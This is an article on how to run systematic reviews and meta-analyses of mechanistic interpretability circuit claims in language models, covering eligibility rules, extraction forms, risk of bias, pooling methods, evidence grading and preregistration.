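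One of their projects followed up a 2025 study of Claude models by Jack Lindsey, published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. Lindsey asked the models to write out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word. The word's representation inside the model was stronger when the model was asked to think about it. *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* reports the same effect in all 14 open models the fellows tested, from 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. Lindsey had seen a larger effect in less capable Claude models, but the fellows found no clear trend with size.

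This is close to what a meta-analysis needs. The fellows measured every model the same way, except that they corrected for unusually large activations in the Gemma models. They divided the effect by its standard deviation across sentences, which put all the models on one scale. They also searched the same number of layers in each model, so deeper models did not have more chances to produce a large effect. However, the 14 models come from only three families, and the finding is about how strongly a model represents a word, not which components are responsible.

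Another Second Look project repeated the toy experiments in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025), which argues that networks are easier to fool with tiny input changes when they store more features than they have dimensions. The fellows confirmed the paper's three main claims about toy models, but some of the numbers changed considerably. For ten features in five dimensions, the paper reported 87.2% accuracy under attack, the released code gave 97.0%, and the fellows' version gave 70.5%. The fellows used a stronger attack, with several random starting points, which the paper describes but the code omits. Running the released code alone would not have shown how much the stronger attack affected accuracy.

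### Closed models, missing code and chosen tasks

Outsiders cannot rerun Lindsey's experiment on Claude because they have no access to its weights. They can test open models to see whether the effect is general, but those tests can neither confirm nor refute the original result for Claude. *Intentional control of internal states in Gemma 3 27B* found the same effect in Gemma, but it was weaker. The difference could come from the model or from some detail of the method.

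Missing code is easier to work around if the model is open. MechEvalAgent found that one human-written project lacked the code for two of its reported experiments and that another included a notebook that would not open. A reviewer can write new code for a circuit test if the paper gives the exact components, prompts and replacement values. If the paper leaves any of these out, the reviewer has to guess, and a different score might only mean that the guess was wrong.

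Rerunning published circuits does not correct for how researchers chose their tasks. If they mainly publish circuits for tasks where the search worked well, rerunning all of them will give accurate scores for an unrepresentative sample. MIB partly addresses this by including ARC and multiple choice, two tasks chosen because they had received little or no study. Low scores on those tasks would suggest that familiar ones like IOI give too favourable a picture, although the new tasks also differ in format and difficulty. A fairer sample would require listing the tasks before anyone searched for their circuits and reporting a result for every one.

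## A protocol for a systematic review of circuit claims

Reviewers can also bias their own results without noticing if they choose the question, the papers or the method of averaging after seeing the findings. Medical reviewers guard against this with a protocol, a written plan they publish before collecting data. Nobody appears to have written one for circuit claims, but most of the parts exist in other fields.

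### A question with one estimand

"Are IOI circuits faithful?" has no single numerical answer, because a faithfulness score depends on the model, the prompts, the metric, the circuit's size and what replaces the rest of the model's activity. A review could instead ask what share of the logit difference remains on new prompts when a circuit with 5% of the model's connections runs normally and the other connections take their values from a random prompt with three different names. The review would cover language models with public weights that prefer the right name on at least 95% of IOI prompts.

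The 5% is needed because a review has to fix either a circuit's size or its faithfulness and measure the other. Tigges and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of a model's performance, so most of their faithfulness scores should be just above 0.8 in every model. An average of those scores would mainly reflect the cut-off.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes a general form for such questions, in which one draws an input and an intervention at random, computes a bounded score, and estimates its average over the population of inputs and interventions. Faithfulness doesn't quite fit this form, because a circuit can score above 1. A review could add a second outcome that does fit, namely whether the circuit gives the same answer as the model on each prompt.

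### Which studies count

A study is eligible if it names a model with public weights, names some components, intervenes on them and measures the effect on a behaviour. Studies that only train probes are ineligible because they don't intervene on components. Studies of closed models such as Claude belong in a separate list, since outsiders can't rescore them. A study that meets the conditions is eligible even if it found no adequate circuit or was published only as a forum post.

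The unit of analysis should be one claim about one model. A paper that tests one claim on five models gets five rows, and ten papers that each make one claim about GPT-2 small get ten rows with the same model identifier. Different versions of a paper share rows, with a note of any changes.

The wording of these rules can greatly change which studies a review includes. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on routing, the choice of which part of an AI system handles each input. Its first eligibility rule left 6,878 records. The requirement that studies evaluate the routing itself, rather than merely use it, then excluded 3,031 of them (44%). A similar boundary separates papers that test a known circuit from those that use one for another purpose, so reviewers should try out their wording on a small sample first.

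### Searching beyond journals

Two reviews from 2026 show how interpretability researchers currently search for papers. Sawant and Krejčí used the preprint server arXiv and Google Scholar. In their methodology section, they describe the search string in general terms without printing it and don't report how many records they found. Lamsiyah and colleagues used Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar and the ACL Anthology, a library of language-processing papers. They report how many records they found and included, and they record each selection decision in a public register. Their appendix lists search topics instead of an exact string, so another team could check their selection decisions more easily than repeat their search.

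Neither review names forums or company research pages among the places it searched, although Lamsiyah and colleagues cite work from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. This is a serious gap for circuits, because a reviewer who searched only databases would find the 87% figure for the IOI circuit but miss Variengien's causal-scrubbing result, in which 22% of the logit difference remained. Variengien published that result as a comment on a forum post.

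As well as databases, a circuit review should search LessWrong, the Alignment Forum, company research pages and the issue trackers of code repositories. Lan and colleagues warn that posts and chat servers can disappear, so reviewers should save a dated copy of everything they include.

Reviewers should also follow citations, without filtering them too tightly. Mai and colleagues traced 52,912 papers linked to the ones they had already found, but screened only those that matched their original search terms, which added one report. They acknowledge that such a search can't find researchers who use different vocabulary, and people who study circuits also write about "subnetworks", "mechanisms" and "pathways". Reviewers can test any search by checking whether it finds items they already know about, including Variengien's comment.

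Two people should then screen each record independently. Mai and colleagues' two reviewers agreed on 92.5% of 13,884 records (kappa = 0.85), and a third reviewer settled the 1,040 disagreements.

### The extraction form

Two people should also fill in the form for every claim and compare their answers, since people make mistakes even on simple facts such as the number of heads. This version of the form extends the earlier list of fields for comparing scores and again uses Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit as the example.

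| Field | What to enter | IOI circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Model and checkpoint | Exact weights, not only the model's name | GPT-2 small, OpenAI's released weights |
| Task and prompts | Templates, number of prompts, corrupted version | IOI; 15 templates; random names, places and objects |
| Baseline accuracy | Full model's result, with the scoring rule | Right name above the other name on 99.3%; logit difference 3.56 |
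| Component type | Heads, neurons, features or connections | Heads at listed positions; MLPs stay on |
| Discovery method | Algorithm, settings and cut-off | Patching along direct paths, then inspection by hand |
| Ablation scheme | Replacement value and where it goes | Average over about seven three-name prompts per template |
| Metric and denominator | Full formula | Circuit's logit difference ÷ model's: 3.10/3.56 = 87% |
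| Circuit size | Number and share of components | 26 of 144 heads (18%) |
| Random control | Score of random circuits of the same size | None given with the 87% |
| Uncertainty | Interval, and whether it covers prompts, searches or models | None given with the 87% |
| Seeds | Training runs and search runs, separately | One trained network, one search |
| Code | Link, and whether it ran | Public; not rerun for this form |
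| Claim wording | Exact words from the abstract | "an explanation for how GPT-2 small performs" the task |

The best-known score for the field's most thoroughly studied circuit, 87%, was published without a standard error, so it can't be included in a weighted average. Rescoring the circuit would provide a standard error and the random control that Shi and colleagues later approximated.

Extractors need separate codes for an explicit "no" and for "not reported". Coding an unreported item as "no" would treat poor reporting as evidence about the experiment.

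### Risk of bias

A risk-of-bias assessment records how a study's design could have distorted its result. Mai and colleagues found no standard tool for machine-learning papers, so they built one with six domains: fair baselines, variation between runs, complete reporting, whether the gain came from the routing itself, contaminated test data, and reproducibility. They rated 38% of 2,184 comparisons as high risk.

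Only three of the six domains affect the overall rating, and variation between runs isn't one of those three. A result from a single run can therefore be rated low risk, even though 75% of the reports gave no repeated runs or intervals. Using the same rule for circuits would be a mistake, because repeating the search can change the result much more than adding prompts does.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists dimensions for evaluating interpretability work, including completeness, stability across seeds and paraphrases, and whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour. Combined with the problems that researchers have found in circuit studies, these suggest six questions:

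- **Selection:** did the researchers score the circuit on prompts that they hadn't used to find it?
- **Comparison:** does it beat random circuits of the same size?
- **Intervention:** does the result hold with a second replacement value?
- **Specificity:** does ablating the circuit leave unrelated tasks mostly intact?
- **Repeatability:** does a new search give a circuit with a similar score?
- **Reporting:** does the paper give results for every task and model that the researchers tried?

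The intervention question addresses a problem that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe, drawing on work by Makelov and colleagues. A patch can combine two signals, one that correlates with a concept but never reaches the output, and another that can reach the output but is normally dormant. The patch then changes the answer through a route the model doesn't ordinarily use.

Lin and Liu would add a question about whether the paper lists its assumptions and stress-tests at least one of them. Reviewers could record the answer, but it shouldn't affect the rating until coders agree better on what counts as a stated assumption.

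### Choosing how to combine results

The reviewer first checks whether the studies agree about what the components compute. If they don't, an average can hide the disagreement completely, as it would have for group multiplication. How to combine the studies then depends on what they measured and how many distinct models they cover.

| What the studies offer | Method | What to report |
|---|---|---|
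| Conflicting explanations of the same components | Comparison in prose | Predictions that differ, and who has tested them |
| Results with a direction but no common scale | Count directions, once per model | Share in each direction, and how many models have no result |
| One estimand, fewer than five models | List the results without an average | Each score with its interval |
| One estimand, five or more models | Random-effects average | Mean, tau and prediction interval |
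| The same, with at least ten models per moderator | Meta-regression | Coefficient and remaining tau |

Five and ten are minimums taken from the usual advice for medical reviews. Meta-regression also needs a moderator that varies within model families. If a group of studies falls in the second row only because the studies used different metrics, reviewers should first try to rescore the circuits, which could move the group to one of the last three rows.

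Counting effects by direction is a weak method, but it is better than counting significant results, since almost any effect becomes significant with enough prompts. Mai and colleagues counted directions because their studies used too many different benchmarks and baselines to average the results. They followed SWiM, a reporting guideline for synthesis without meta-analysis, and gave each proportion a confidence interval.

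Their results show how much the denominator matters. Among reports on "soft" routing, which blends the outputs of several components, 43% of those that mention computation report using less of it. Nearly half don't mention it, so the share of all soft-routing reports is 22%.

Counting circuits instead of models causes a different error. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, resampling gave a lower faithfulness score than mean ablation for six of eight circuits. Treating these as eight independent results gives a rate of 75%, with a 95% interval of about 41% to 93%. But the circuits come from only two models. Resampling lowered all four scores in GPT-2 small, while in the other model it lowered two and raised two, so the review should count one model with a consistent result and one with a mixed result.

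### Many estimates from one model

GPT-2 small will supply far more rows than any other model, and an ordinary random-effects average would treat each one as new evidence.

Statisticians have met this problem in many-analyst studies, in which separate teams analyse one dataset to see how much their choices matter. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis for Many-Analysts and Multiverse Studies*, propose a correction that uses the information in the dataset only once. If $K$ analyses have the same standard error $SE$, and tau-squared is the variance between analyses, the two methods give

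$$SE_{\text{standard}} = \sqrt{\frac{SE^2 + \tau^2}{K}}, \qquad SE_{\text{single dataset}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{\tau^2}{K}}$$

More analyses reduce the uncertainty about how analysts' choices affect the result, but they can't reduce the sampling error of the shared data. The calculation has two steps:

1. Estimate tau-squared with an ordinary random-effects model.
2. Multiply each sampling variance by $K$, keep tau-squared fixed at the first estimate, and fit the model again.

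The published R code does this correctly, but one sentence in the paper says to multiply the standard errors by the weights, which would make them smaller. Anyone using the method should therefore follow the code.

In one test, 29 teams had used the same 146,028 pairings of footballers and referees to study whether darker-skinned players receive more red cards. The standard method gave an odds ratio of 1.27, with an interval of 1.20 to 1.35, and the corrected method gave 1.24, with an interval of 1.11 to 1.39. The conclusion was the same, but the corrected interval was almost twice as wide.

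With more analyses, the correction can change the conclusion. In 1,667 analyses of technology use and well-being among British adolescents, the standard interval for the association was −0.011 to −0.009, which looks like firm evidence of a tiny harm. The corrected interval was −0.03 to 0.01, which includes zero. Averaging Mahale's 15,840 combinations of settings in GPT-2 small in the ordinary way would also produce an interval that is too narrow.

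For circuits, the correction gives one estimate per model, and the reviewer still has to pool these estimates with an ordinary random-effects model. In the earlier hypothetical example, ten papers reported 0.85 for one model, and two other models had one paper each. If the ten scores each have a standard error of 0.05, the standard method would give their combined estimate a standard error of 0.016. The corrected method keeps it at 0.05, so the model counts once and the average over the three models returns to 0.65.

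The method requires analyses that address the same estimand, so a reviewer should combine resampling scores separately from mean-ablation scores. It also assumes that the estimates are completely dependent. Papers that test the same weights on different prompts have partly independent sampling errors, so their corrected interval will be somewhat too wide, which is safer than too narrow.

### Grading a body of evidence

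GRADE, the usual system in medicine, rates confidence in a finding as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and observational evidence starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecision and signs of unpublished studies.

Mai and colleagues adapted GRADE to machine learning, but their paper gives two different starting ratings for comparisons between methods. These comparisons start at low in the methods section, but every rating starts at high in the caption of the results table. Their best-supported comparison ended at low despite several serious concerns, which is consistent only with a high starting rating. A protocol for reviewing circuit claims has to set the starting rating in advance.

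A sensible rule would set the starting level of certainty by the scope of the claim. Ablation is a controlled experiment on the model being studied, so a claim about that model could start at high. A claim about language models in general rests on a handful of models that researchers chose for convenience, so it should start at low. Under this rule, the faithfulness of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small would start at high and lose at least one level for inconsistency, because the score ranges from 0.644 to 0.956 depending on the ablation. The claim that other models perform IOI with the same types of head would start at low and fall to very low, because Xu found that a different type was most important in each of three models.

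Mechanistic Validity, the website that includes *Verdicts*, offers a five-tier system designed for circuits. Each tier adds requirements to the one before.

| Tier | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| Proposed | A precise, testable claim and at least one measurement |
| Causally suggestive | Ablation changes the behaviour more than ablating random components does |
| Mechanistically supported | The components are also sufficient and specific, and the result is repeatable |
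| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree, and the result extends to new prompts or model sizes |
| Validated (within scope) | Every component has a known function, and a new quantitative prediction has come true |

Two further verdicts, "underdetermined" and "disconfirmed", are not part of the scale. "Underdetermined" applies when the evidence fits several explanations equally well, and it would have been the right verdict on group multiplication before the third paper.

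A claim's weakest type of evidence limits its tier. This is better than adding up points, which could let excellent ablation results make up for an unreliable measurement. Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* page recommends the second or third tier as the default for circuit work on one model and one task.

The *Verdicts* page names no author, so readers can't tell whether the graders have worked on any of the claims they grade. Several of the site's statements also need correcting or qualifying:

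- **Greater-than circuit.** *Verdicts* places it in the third tier, but Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* page places it in the second and attributes the comparison of years to "successor heads". Hanna, Liu and Variengien, who described the circuit in 2023, attributed it mainly to late MLPs.
- **IOI circuit.** Both pages say that Miller and colleagues showed its faithfulness falling below 50% under other kinds of ablation. That can hold only for particular settings. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.644 with resampling, and Miller and colleagues found no significant difference between resampling and averaging when they ablated connections.
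- **Induction heads.** *Verdicts* says that Olsson and colleagues demonstrated necessity, sufficiency and specificity. Their ablations covered only networks of up to six layers, and they rated several of their own lines of evidence as medium or weak.

The first discrepancy is the most worrying for a reviewer because the same site gave the same circuit two different grades. The tiers are useful for identifying missing evidence, but before using them as data, a review team should have two people grade the same claims independently and report how often they agree.

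The tiers also differ from GRADE in that a tier describes a single claim, while a GRADE rating describes what all the studies together support. A review could use both, with a tier in each row of the extraction table and a GRADE rating for each main conclusion.

### Checklists and false assurance

A study can satisfy every item on a checklist and still be wrong, and readers may then trust it more than they would have without the checklist.

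Lan and colleagues anticipate the problem and reply that guidelines should set minimum requirements and be one consideration among many, never a definitive test. Passing an audit makes a study more credible, but the audit can itself leave out an important test. In their hypothetical example, a study of a medical model has sound prompts, baselines and reproducible plots. It fails only when the auditors measure logit difference instead of probability and find that several supposedly important components have little effect.

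The reply is reasonable, but their own demonstration shows how easily a checklist can mislead. They used a language model to check whether a written explanation of a toy IOI circuit contained evidence for ten requirements. The explanation passed eight, including robustness and comparison with null baselines, and failed only on repeated seeds and the handling of ties. The tool checks the text without running an experiment, so a tick means only that the paper mentions a test, though a reader could easily take it to mean more.

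Reviewers can reduce this risk by never publishing a total score and by requiring a number for each answer, such as the score of the random circuits. They should also separate what a paper reports from what others have reproduced.

Lan and colleagues' larger proposal is the public reviewing platform described earlier. Researchers would also use it to debate guidelines on pages that anyone can revise, and people following a claim would receive a warning if one of its assumptions proved false. This would suit circuit research, where a single rescoring can change how people read an old result. The platform has no users yet, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on getting them. They hope public portfolios of reviews and credit for partial contributions will attract people, but researchers still advance their careers mainly by publishing new papers.

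Most of the extraction form is likely to remain useful as methods change, since any ablation needs a replacement value and any score needs a denominator. Some critics think it is too early for standards because the field changes so quickly, but Lan and colleagues answer that activation patching and circuit discovery are likely to outlast specific tools.

### Preregistration and exploratory work

Preregistration means publishing a prediction and an analysis plan before seeing the data. Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* applies it to interpretability. Researchers derive a prediction from a proposed mechanism, register it before generating the test data, and test it on models they haven't examined. They then intervene on the mechanism with proper controls and check whether the claim generalizes.

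Preregistration can't cover all circuit research, because people searching for a circuit don't know what they will find. A registered plan that allowed only planned analyses would have made it harder for Wang and colleagues to pursue their accidental discovery of the backup name movers. The natural time to register is after the search, when researchers can fix the list of components, the ablation scheme, the metric and the result that would count against their claim, and then test the circuit on new prompts or models. They can also register the list of tasks before searching and promise to report every one, without predicting the results.

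Registration is also easier to evade here than in medicine, where nobody can know a trial's outcome before treating the patients. Anyone can test a public model in minutes and register the prediction afterwards without leaving a trace. Private test prompts, such as those in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, make such evasion harder. A prediction about a model not yet released would be more convincing still.

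The reviewers should register their own protocol. They will probably have to change it, which is fine if readers can see the changes. Mai and colleagues list eight amendments to theirs. They also label their comparison of 20 families of methods as exploratory, because they defined the families after extracting the data.

### Reporting the review

PRISMA 2020 is the standard checklist for reporting systematic reviews. Its 27 items include the search strategy, the selection process and the funding, and it comes with a flow diagram that accounts for every record from search to inclusion. A review can follow a PRISMA guideline and still have poor methods or incomplete reporting. For example, Sawant and Krejčí used the version for scoping reviews, which calls for at least one full search strategy, but their methodology section doesn't contain one.

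Reviewers who use AI need to report more. *PRISMA-LLM* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) proposes 16 additional items, such as the exact model and prompts, how many records people and AI each processed, and what share of the AI's output a person checked. It also defines five levels of technical detail, from off-the-shelf software to teams of agents. The levels describe a system's complexity, but a simple tool that excludes papers by itself may need more checking than a complex one that only drafts text.

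The PRISMA-LLM proposal draws on 888 papers about automating reviews. Among 118 papers that assessed language models only positively, 52% still reported that the system was less reliable than its task required. PRISMA-LLM is not an official extension of PRISMA, and it has not yet gone through a formal consensus process or user testing.

Mai and colleagues' review shows why such items are needed. It reports kappas of 0.80 and 0.66 for the pilot of its risk-of-bias tool. These came from "independent automated evaluations" according to one section and from "two independent reviewers" according to another. Agreement between two runs of a language model is much weaker evidence than agreement between two people, and a reader can't tell which the review measured.
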